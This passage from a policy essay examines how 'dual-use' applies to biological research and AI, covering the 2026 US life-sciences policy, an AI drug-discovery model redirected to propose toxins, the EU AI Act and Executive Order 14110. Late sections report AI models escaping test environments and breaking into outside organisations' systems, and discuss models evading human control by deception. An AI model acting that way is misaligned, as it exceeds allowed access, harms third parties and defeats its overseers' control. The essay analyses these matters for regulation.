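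The policy's seven outcomes closely follow the board's categories, with some changes. Disrupting immunity now counts even if there is a clinical justification, although a footnote allows officials to weigh the value of new medical countermeasures. The category for making a more harmful agent now includes creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The policy applies to every biological agent, whereas earlier rules used lists of agents. To be covered, research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

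The maker's intention matters much less than it did, because the policy covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes. A project can therefore break the rules by accident. Nobody has to steal or misuse the research for the policy to apply, since an escape from the laboratory could have the same consequences. The new rules treat the research itself as the danger, whereas the old phrase "dual-use" suggested good research that somebody else might abuse.

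Officials and scientists disagree about how clear the rules are. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard". 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, sees the policy as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

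The timing is also uncertain. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, a period that ended in mid-November 2026. Another gives them 180 days, until January 2027, to issue guidance on implementation. The suspensions continue until both the guidance and the new review system are in place.

The most important part of the policy for AI is that it does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign "entity of concern" takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make what the software designed. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to monitor the use of AI in biology rather than withhold funding from it. A federally funded laboratory could therefore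 train the protein model without breaking the rules, but might break them by producing one of its designs.

### A drug-discovery program turned around

One reason to worry about purely computational work is a demonstration by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Fabio Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company whose software proposes new medicines. The company normally used toxicity data to steer the software away from harmful substances. An international security conference was exploring how people might misuse such tools, and the team considered making the software look for toxic substances instead, first as a thought experiment and then by actually trying it.

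Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours on an ordinary computer, including known chemical weapons and many new and potentially toxic ones. Urbina told the magazine that "it wasn't any different from something we had done before".

The software meets all of Forge's initial conditions. Its purpose was to find medicines, it had a harmful second use, and nobody at the company had intended that use. The software was still dual-use after its developers published an account of the harmful use, so foresight is a poor test of whether something is dual-use.

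The number 40,000 is less informative than it looks, because a poisoner needs only one substance that works and a way to make it. The team produced a list on a computer, and a predicted toxin may turn out to be harmless, unstable or impossible to manufacture. The list included known weapons, which suggests that the software was searching in the right area, but people already knew about those. The people running the software were also professionals with a working drug-design system. The demonstration had no comparison group of chemists without the software, so it didn't measure how much the software would add to what a capable wrongdoer could already do. It did show that people can turn a beneficial model to a harmful purpose quickly and cheaply.

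### From viruses to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis want governments and companies to treat powerful generative AI as dual-use research of concern. They don't propose to ban it, and research on altered viruses continued under the biology rules for dual-use research. They expect the label to make developers test models, publish the results and agree on who is responsible when something goes wrong. Their recommendations include independent testers and hidden watermarks in machine-written text. They also warn against filtering language so heavily that chatbots become bland.

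Part of the comparison with biology works well, because in both fields the same work can bring large benefits and large dangers, and published results are hard to take back. Grinbaum and Adomaitis answer the objection that viruses exist in nature and AI models don't by noting that the altered H5N1 viruses didn't either. They also see a similarity in cost. Standard biological parts made genetic engineering accessible to amateurs, and in 2023 researchers at Stanford University published Alpaca, a capable language model that was cheap to reproduce.

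Grinbaum and Adomaitis draw a broader conclusion from the Alpaca example than it supports. The Stanford team fine-tuned a model that Meta had already trained at much greater expense, so the example shows only that adapting a model had become cheap. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also reject a comparison with nuclear technology because uranium is scarce and models are not. That seems too hasty for the largest models. Few organisations can afford the 5×10^25 operations used to train the general model, so the comparison with uranium holds reasonably well until somebody releases or steals the weights.

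The seven categories apply less well to language models. Each of the board's categories describes the result of a particular experiment, so a committee can use them to pick out a few projects from thousands. The counterparts mostly describe language models in general. Nearly any capable model can write disinformation or lower the cost of an attack, so a regulator can't use those criteria to choose which models to examine. Some of the counterparts also describe a different kind of change. A virus with a wider host range can infect more kinds of victim, but the counterpart for language models is about how many people can become attackers.

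Grinbaum and Adomaitis also acknowledge that the biology rules depend mainly on the government's power to withhold research grants, which the companies that build large language models hardly need. They add that the rules have worked imperfectly even in biology. Under the board's guidelines, scientists were supposed to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of possible damage, and few biologists could apply that in the lab. Grinbaum and Adomaitis still see political value in the label as a public acknowledgement of how much language models matter. That may be true, but a label whose main value is symbolic doesn't settle which models need a review.

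### What language-technology researchers think it means

Kaffee and colleagues asked people who build language technology what they understood dual use to mean. They ran an anonymous 23-question online survey from April to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and advertised it on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 finished. Most of the 48 worked at universities, and only four were in Asia or Africa.

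Survey respondents commented on a definition that counted a task as dual use if someone could deliberately turn it to "a harmful (secondary) purpose" as well as its main one. Some 56 per cent (27 people) agreed with the definition, but most respondents found it too vague and asked what "task" and "harmful" meant.

The gap between respondents' concern and action was wide. While 77 per cent called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, 46 per cent thought about it often or always. In 31.8 per cent of the answers about prevention, respondents said they did nothing to prevent misuse, and in 22.7 per cent they said they tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to abuse. Only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institutions' support. The harms they feared most often included manipulation, the oppression of marginalised groups and surveillance. They mentioned military use less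 often.

With 48 answers, the 56 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if the sample were random. It wasn't random, because, as Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge, people who care about misuse are more likely to finish a survey on it. We therefore can't infer from the figures what the field as a whole believes. The comments are more useful, because they show where the definition confused people who would have to apply it.

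Kaffee and colleagues define dual use differently, as the "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful ...". The artefacts are code, data and models. They take harm to mean violence rather than "sanction", their term for force that those in power regard as justified, such as a penalty for breaking a regulation.

The new wording addresses the complaint about vagueness but creates another problem. It defines dual use as something a person does, whereas the original definition treated it as something a tool was open to. Read literally, the new definition means that a model cannot be a case of dual use until somebody abuses it, which is too late for a researcher deciding whether to publish. The checklist in the same paper implicitly returns to the earlier idea by having researchers consider whether anyone *can* use their work for surveillance, military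 applications, oppression or manipulation. The exclusion of sanction is also hard to reconcile with the checklist, because a government that puts its citizens under surveillance will usually say that the surveillance is justified.

Kaffee and colleagues' treatment of harmful purposes is just as debatable. They don't count software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend as dual-use, because they consider its primary use harmful. Many of the people who build such software would say its purpose is public safety. As with Forge's view of weapons, the label depends on a moral judgement on which reasonable people could disagree.

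### The kitchen knife

If dual use means only that people could use something for good or ill, it covers almost every object in a house. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of kitchen knives, which every cook needs and which are used in at least half of knife crimes. They add that holding the manufacturer responsible would be very strange. This objection succeeds against such a minimal definition, so writers who want to keep the broad sense have added thresholds.

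Grinbaum and Adomaitis say a technology should have a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, which a knife lacks because its user has to attack people one at a time. The 2026 US policy considers both severity, such as overwhelmed hospitals, and likelihood. A project "has the potential" for a bad outcome only if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The Fink report's definition depends on directness. Boulanin and colleagues based their answer about pick-up trucks on the extra help that AI gives a wrongdoer.

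That last idea, added risk, can be written as a rough formula:

added risk = (chance of success with the tool − chance without it) × number of attempts × harm per success

The choice of threshold matters, as some invented figures show. Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 10,000 times a year and a new model raises their success rate from 2 to 3 per cent, adding 100 frauds a year. Suppose also that ten groups a year attempt a mass poisoning and the model raises each group's chance of success from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, adding an average of one attack a century. If such an attack would kill 10,000 people, that averages 100 extra deaths a year. A rule based on likelihood would catch the fraud and probably miss the poisoning, while a rule based on severity would do the reverse.

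Added risk is probably the best answer to the kitchen knife example, because a new brand of knife gives a murderer nothing that the old ones didn't. But someone has to estimate what wrongdoers could do without the tool, and the drug-discovery demonstration included no such estimate. The estimate also has to change as tools spread. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the model before, a regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor would see no alarming increase and approve all ten, even though the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high.

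The directness criterion has a similar weakness. A language model's output almost never causes harm directly, since a person still has to send the letter or run the code. A strict reading would therefore exclude nearly every model, while a reading loose enough to include them would again cover ordinary objects such as a knife.

Every threshold also leaves some victims out. A stalker who uses a chatbot to track down a former partner does serious harm, but a rule based on scale would not cover it because it affects only one person. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* argues that the focus on dual use "of concern" has distorted debate in the life sciences and led people to neglect less immediate kinds of misuse. Respondents to Kaffee and colleagues' survey worried mostly about manipulation, oppression and surveillance, which often do their damage gradually. Legislators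 may still be right to start with catastrophes, since they cannot regulate everything at once. But that is a choice about priorities, and a different legislature could start elsewhere without misunderstanding the term "dual-use".

### The test models under the broad definition

The protein model easily fits the general idea. Its developer intends it for finding new medicines, but someone else could use it to look for toxins. The potential harm also meets a threshold of severity. It is less clear that the model would contribute to the harm directly, because someone with a laboratory would still have to make the toxin. Whether the model adds any risk depends on how it compares with existing protein-design tools.

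The general model's primary purpose is hard to name. If helping people with almost any task counts as one, the model is dual-use, because a criminal could use the software flaws it finds. Its safeguards also support the label under Forge's wording, since a developer who trains a model to refuse some requests has evidently foreseen the misuse and doesn't want it. Under a definition that required the harm to be unforeseen, the same safeguards would help to exempt the model. There is also the question of which of the model's many skills should count. US rules addressed it with a list of dangerous capabilities, and the developer faces it again with each user request.

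Whether the image model counts as dual-use depends on what one thinks of the army. Forge would call target identification a bad use whoever the army was defending. A defence ministry that considers its targets lawful would disagree, though it might concede that another government could use the model to identify demonstrators, which is enough to meet the bare definition. If the threshold is mass casualties or help with CBRN weapons, the model probably doesn't count as dual-use.

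## Foreseen and unforeseen purposes: the European approach

The broad sense of "dual-use" covers uses outside the maker's purposes, and a use can fall outside them in four different ways. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products and models, has rules that are relevant to all four, although, as CFG points out, it does not describe any AI model as dual-use.

### Four ways of going beyond a purpose

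A provider can forbid a use and still expect it to happen. Companies that sell access to chatbots ban fraud in their terms of service, but they also pay staff to look for fraudsters, which shows that they expect some users to break the terms.

Other uses are unforeseen. In 2017 Strava, whose app records runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of its users' routes. A couple of months later, a student noticed that soldiers using the app as Strava intended had revealed the outlines of military bases on the map, in places where hardly anyone else went jogging.

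A new use can also be harmless. For example, a program sold for checking contracts might turn out to be good at finding mistakes in knitting patterns, and a hobbyist might use it for that.

Finally, some models, such as the general model, never had one purpose to depart from.

A company can prepare for fraud before it releases a model. For a use that nobody has thought of, it has to watch what happens after release and be able to change or withdraw the model, which is impossible once the weights are open. The knitting needs no response. Unexpected uses can also become foreseeable. After newspapers reported on Strava's map, other firms that published location data had reason to expect that kind of leak.

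### Whose purpose counts

Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions, a bank builds it into a customer-service assistant under its own name, and a customer gets the assistant to write a threatening letter. Each has a different purpose, and the Act gives most weight to the provider's. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name, so the bank is the assistant's provider.

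Officials determine the intended purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. A company therefore can't advertise a use and then disclaim it in the small print. This approach also avoids a difficulty with Forge's definition, because officials don't have to work out what anyone privately wanted.

The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The test is what a provider could reasonably have expected. A use that nobody could have expected doesn't qualify, but a firm gains nothing by failing to study its own product. Using a chatbot for fraud easily qualifies, and so does trying to get round its safeguards. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a journal article, notes that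 carefully worded requests have already proved effective at getting round them.

The definition doesn't mention harm. Under a literal reading, the hobbyist who checks knitting patterns with contract software is misusing it if the provider could have predicted that use. This matters little in practice, because the definition applies mainly in the rules for high-risk systems. Providers of those systems must assess the dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights from both proper use and foreseeable misuse.

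White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition of misuse for relying on an intended purpose without explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party sets it. (A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system, other than for private purposes.) Under the Act's definition of intended purpose, the provider sets it. But anyone, including a customer, who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of an employee who uses Microsoft's assistant Copilot to screen job applications although Microsoft forbids it. The employer might then acquire those duties without noticing. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, amendments have delayed the rules for the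 main list of high-risk uses until 2 December 2027.

The Act gives the least weight to the private user's purpose. The bank's customer isn't a deployer and has no duties under it, although criminal law may well cover the letter. The Act treats such a person mainly as a risk for companies to anticipate.

Grasso (2026) argues in *Upstream Dual-Use* that examining a model at the point of use starts too late. In this account, developers' choices of data, labels and tests also make the model look authoritative, and institutions then move it between administration, security and law enforcement without fresh scrutiny. This is a useful reminder that developers' choices affect which later uses seem acceptable. But Grasso presents the argument as a hypothesis, and one of the brief examples, Australia's Robodebt scheme, fits poorly. The scheme, which pursued people for welfare debts, averaged their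 annual incomes instead of using a trained model, and officials had chosen that method for that purpose.

### Is AI "omni-use"?

Some writers think "dual-use" suggests too few uses. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, prefers "omni-use" in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book written with Michael Bhaskar, because AI is so versatile.

The claim is literally false, since the protein model can't write a letter. But it is nearly true of the largest models, and that is a problem for the broad sense of "dual-use", because if a developer wants people to use a model for almost anything, hardly any use falls outside its purpose.

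Developers do exclude some uses, such as fraud and weapons, in their terms of service, and a defender of the broad sense can cite these exclusions. But a forbidden use is then outside the purpose only because the developer recognised it as harmful and listed it. A developer with a short list would have fewer uses to worry about than a competitor with a long one, even if their models were identical. For general models, the broad sense therefore works only if it is based on the harms themselves and someone other than the developer decides which harms count. The original version still works for narrow models, such as the protein model.

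The term "omni-use" doesn't help regulators much either, because it applies to a weak chatbot as well as to the most capable model. Electricity is one of the most versatile technologies, and governments regulate it largely through rules for wiring and appliances. The EU first took a similar approach to AI.

### Why rules about purpose were not enough

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, classified AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, imposed heavy duties on high-risk ones such as recruitment, and left most others unregulated. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) traces the idea of intended purpose to product safety law and finds that it "sits awkwardly" with tools like ChatGPT. A lift has one purpose, so an inspector knows what to test. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, recounts that the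 draft had no rules for general-purpose models and that legislators added them after generative AI spread rapidly.

If the rules for a general-purpose model depended on its intended purpose, the developer's duties would depend on how it worded the model's instructions. If it declared that the model was meant to help with any task, it would have to meet the high-risk rules for every high-risk use, including recruiting staff, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. If it instead forbade all high-risk uses, it would escape those rules and leave the burden to customers, who know little about how it trained the model. Adding foreseeable misuse wouldn't help, because almost any misuse is foreseeable in a model that can do almost anything.

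The Act therefore has separate rules for models that don't depend on the model's purpose. A general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. A company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model still has to follow the purpose-based rules for the tool.

The Act's strictest rules for models concern systemic risk, which it defines by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies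 build on the models.

The word "actual" means that a harm that has already happened can count towards systemic risk even if no reasonable provider would have predicted it. The definition of misuse, by contrast, excludes unforeseeable uses.

### From computing power to legal duties

An official who wants to know which duties apply to a model first has to decide whether it is general-purpose. The Act's articles set no numerical threshold. Its preamble, which isn't binding, suggests that a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and learned by predicting missing pieces of a large amount of data. In July 2025, the European Commission added a test based on computation in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025),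 a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The test is only indicative, and a model that only transcribes speech could pass it and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines aren't binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

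The next question is whether the model poses systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act's text as of July 2026, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The general model, at 5×10^25, is well over the line. By the rule of thumb for training compute, it crossed the line after this many word-pieces:

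10^25 ÷ (6 × 4×10^11) ≈ 4.2×10^12

That is 4.2 trillion of the 21 trillion it learned from, a fifth of the way through training. The developer has to notify the Commission even earlier. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, gives the deadline as two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. A developer that has planned the whole training run knows before it begins that the model will meet the condition. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence.

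The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists the factors it should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. If at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model, the Commission presumes that it has a high impact on the market. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive. These criteria allow officials to designate a dangerous model that needed unusually little computation, provided they know about it.

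| | General-purpose AI model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | More than 10^23 operations, and generates language or turns text into images or video | More than 10^25 operations, or a designation by the Commission |
| Main duties | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content | All of these, and also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack |

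*EU AI Act*, an unofficial guide, sets out the same two tiers of duties, which fall on providers. According to Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Fact Sheet 5*, a business that only uses a general-purpose model has no specific duties regarding the model itself.

In May 2025, White & Case asked how much fine-tuning would make someone the provider of a new model. The guidelines, issued two months later, set a rough threshold of more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so a company can greatly change a model's behaviour, and even remove its safeguards, without taking on a provider's duties for the model.

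The Act's two tests for systemic risk can also give different results. The definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models, while the 10^25 threshold is fixed. As the best models improve, a model just over the threshold will fall further behind them, yet the presumption will still apply to it. The Commission can change the threshold, which its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes as "currently under review". Raising it would reduce the burden on developers of older and weaker models. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after a better one appears, and an absolute test of capability would handle that case better than a comparison with the most advanced models.

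### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The Act tells providers to assess systemic risks but gives no binding list of them. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice instead of working out their own way to comply. The code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
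- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Three of these involve someone misusing a model, so they fit the broad sense of "dual-use". Loss of control doesn't fit, because there may be no user who wants the harmful result. The list doesn't include military use. It also leaves out harm to a single victim, because the code covers only large-scale harm.

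The European Commission explains systemic risk with examples from recital 110, part of the Act's preamble. One is that a model might lower the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. CFG therefore went too far when it wrote in 2024 that the Act did not explicitly address potential military uses such as making weapons. However, the binding articles don't mention this risk, and the code, which does, is voluntary.

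### Military, defence and national security uses

Export-control rules can restrict a product because of its possible military use, whereas the AI Act exempts systems because of their actual military use. Article 2(3), as reproduced by activeMind.legal, excludes AI systems that public bodies or private companies supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Some UN discussions of AI similarly leave out military matters.

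artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives two main reasons for the exclusion. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. The recital also explains what happens to systems with more than one purpose. If a company sells a camera system to both armies and shopping centres, the Act applies and the company must comply. If it sells the system only to shopping centres and an army later buys one, the army's use is outside the Act, but the company's civilian business is still covered. If the army then lends its system to the police, the Act applies again, and whoever uses it for policing must make sure that it complies.

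The word "exclusively" therefore stops a company from escaping the Act by finding one military customer. The exclusion still leaves a gap, because the Act sets no safety requirements for an army's own use. The exclusion also mentions AI systems but not models, so it is unclear whether it applies to a general-purpose model built solely for an army.

The hardest cases involve security agencies. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, national security is difficult to separate from public security. The Act exempts intelligence services but not police forces, yet both could use the same program to scan travellers' records for terrorists, and they may share an office and a database. A government that wanted to avoid the Act would have a reason to describe its police work as national security.

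### Enforcement and the research exemption

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 people.

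Several incidents soon tested these powers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. These incidents come closest to the code's "loss of control" category. None of the four kinds of departure from a purpose describes them well, because no user chose to attack anyone.

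*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, found them insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the matter an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials had sent the requests and were assessing the replies.

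The companies could argue in their defence that the incidents happened during research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and a separate clause exempts research, testing and development before release. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says the Act is product legislation built around a product's arrival on the market. That makes it hard to apply to an unreleased model.

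The Commission takes a different view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The notification deadline supports this reading, since a developer may have to notify the Commission before training has finished. But the legal definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in development, which counts against this reading.

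Much may depend on what the companies were doing with the models besides testing them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system that it puts into service. An exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume an in-house model is out of scope, and notes that OpenAI gave an "internal-only research model" the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. The research defence looks fairly strong if OpenAI's staff only ran experiments on that model, but weak if they also used it for everyday work.

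On a literal reading of the Act, the break-ins don't in themselves defeat the defence. The exemption for research excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, in order to gather data. Nobody at OpenAI intended to try out a model on Hugging Face. This reading would impose more rules on a company that planned a careful real-world trial than on one whose model reached the real world by accident, which can hardly be what legislators wanted.

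The Commission already seems to think that some duties apply during testing. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its strongest power may not achieve much. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider ordered to restrict a model can say it has shut that model down and is using another. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out the safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has solved the problem.

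### The three test models under the Act

The protein model is probably not covered by the rules for general-purpose models. Its 2 billion parameters exceed the mark in the preamble and its 5×10^23 operations exceed the guidelines' threshold, but it produces protein sequences instead of language or images, and protein design is a narrow range of tasks. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must consider whether a model works with biological sequences, but it can designate only general-purpose models. The purpose-based rules don't help much either. Looking for toxins is a foreseeable misuse of the protein model, but designing medicines in a laboratory is not on the main list of high-risk uses, so the provider has no duty to assess that misuse and has the fewest duties of any provider in the test cases, even though its model has the most direct link to chemical and biological weapons.

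The general model carries the most obligations. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. If the developer has signed the code, it must also assess all four named risks. Cyberattacks are the obvious one to start with, because the model is good at finding software flaws. The developer's safeguards count as a way of reducing risk, but neither they nor the decision to keep the weights closed changes how the model is classified.

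How the rules treat the image model depends on what it produces. If it describes pictures in sentences, it generates language, and at 10^24 operations it is probably a general-purpose model, though well below the threshold for systemic risk. Because its weights are open, a suitable licence would excuse the developer from most of the paperwork, but the developer would still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content. If the model can only draw boxes around objects in a picture, it is probably too narrow for even these two duties to apply.

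The army that fine-tuned the image model has no duties under the Act, because identifying targets is a purely military use. Even if the Act applied, the army would not have become the provider of a new model, because its fine-tuning took about 1/55,000 of the original computation. The developer has no duty to prevent the army's use. If the army lent its targeting system to the police to pick out demonstrators, the Act would apply to the police, and the Act's limits on identifying people by their faces in public places could rule out the plan.

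## The American "dual-use foundation model"

The EU regulates the most capable models without calling them dual-use, but the United States used the term in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so it can bind companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but agencies and researchers had already based a good deal of work on its definition.

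The definition is in section 3(k), which appears in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). A dual-use foundation model is an AI model that meets five conditions:

- its developer trained it on "broad data";
- it "generally uses self-supervision";
- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
- people can apply it in a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

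The section gives three examples of serious risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Its last sentence says that a model with safeguards still falls in the category.

### Size and generality

The order doesn't define "broad data", which presumably means text, code and images from many sources rather than one hospital's X-rays. Self-supervision means learning by predicting missing parts of the data, so nobody has to label it by hand. The word "generally" allows for later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts its weights based on each attempt's score.

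The parameter clause is vague at the edge, since 12 billion may or may not count as "tens of billions". This matters little for the most expensive models. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the amount of data that a model with 8 billion parameters would need to reach 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 8×10^9) ≈ 2.1×10^15 word-pieces

That is about a hundred times what the general model learned from, and a developer with that much computing power would almost certainly build a larger model. In practice, the clause therefore excludes small, cheap models, some of which may be dangerous. The drug-discovery software that proposed 40,000 toxic substances ran on an ordinary computer. It also would not have met the clause on wide applicability, because it did only one kind of work.

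### High performance at dangerous tasks

Read strictly, the definition requires a model to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk, but not to increase that risk. A model might qualify if it explained how to make a nerve agent only as well as an old textbook already available in libraries.

The weapons example is more demanding than the cyber example because it requires a model to add risk. It covers "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, and an official can't tell whether a model does this without knowing how hard those tasks were before. The cyber example covers "powerful offensive cyber operations" that rely on automated ways of finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, even if attackers already had tools that worked as well.

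The weapons example also mentions only help to non-experts, so a model that helped a trained virologist make a virus more dangerous would not fit its wording. Because the words "such as by" leave the list of examples open, officials could still have counted that model, but they would have had to rely on the general phrase about serious risk.

The clause about easy modification probably extends the category furthest. To show that its model falls outside the definition, a developer has to establish what other people could turn it into, and the order doesn't define "easily". The army in the test case fine-tuned the image model with about 1/55,000 of the original computation. If "easily" refers only to the amount of computation, nearly all fine-tuning qualifies, but much less does if it also covers scarce expertise and data. A developer can most directly test what its model could become by fine-tuning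 it for a dangerous task and measuring how well it performs, though this creates a small version of the danger being studied.

The rule on safeguards makes sense for similar reasons, since a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The drawback is that a company can't leave the category by making its product safer. The order partly made up for this by requiring companies to describe their safety measures to the government, so officials could at least tell which developers were careful.

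### A definition without an army

Section 3(k) does not mention armed forces or military use. The closest term it uses is "security", and its weapons example concerns non-experts. When the order lists the biological tests that companies should report, it refers to the use of weapons by "non-state actors", a term that excludes armies.

The military connection in Biden's order is its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Agencies could use it to get information from AI companies without a new law from Congress. But the government wanted the information mostly because terrorists, criminals or the models themselves might do harm.

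The definition therefore uses "dual-use" in the broad sense, with a high threshold of severity. It fits even that sense loosely, because it doesn't require the model to have a good use or its maker to have good intentions. If a criminal group trained a large general model to design poisons, the result would be a dual-use foundation model, though it would not be dual-use under Forge's definition. This is an advantage for regulators, who can classify a model without considering the developer's motives.

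The third example, about evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", describes a model's behavior rather than anyone's use of it. Someone who designs a weapon with a model is using it, but if a model deceives the people supervising it, perhaps nobody wanted that result. The *Glossary* in a 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, explains the clause as referring to "the as-yet speculative risk that AI systems will evade human control". The clause could also be read as covering a user who gets a model to hide something from an employer or the police.

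The NTIA set aside the risk of loss of control because AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) could not yet handle complex or open-ended work. That judgement is now out of date, because models from several companies broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems in 2026. Including loss of control in the definition conveniently gave officials one set of reports for both it and misuse, but it also put two problems with different remedies under one label. A company can reduce misuse by checking who its customers are, but those checks do nothing about a model that misbehaves in the company's own laboratory.

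### Who had to report

Section 4.2 of the order tied reporting requirements to this definition. The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose them on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". A company had to report its training plans, who held the model weights and how it protected both from theft. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws.

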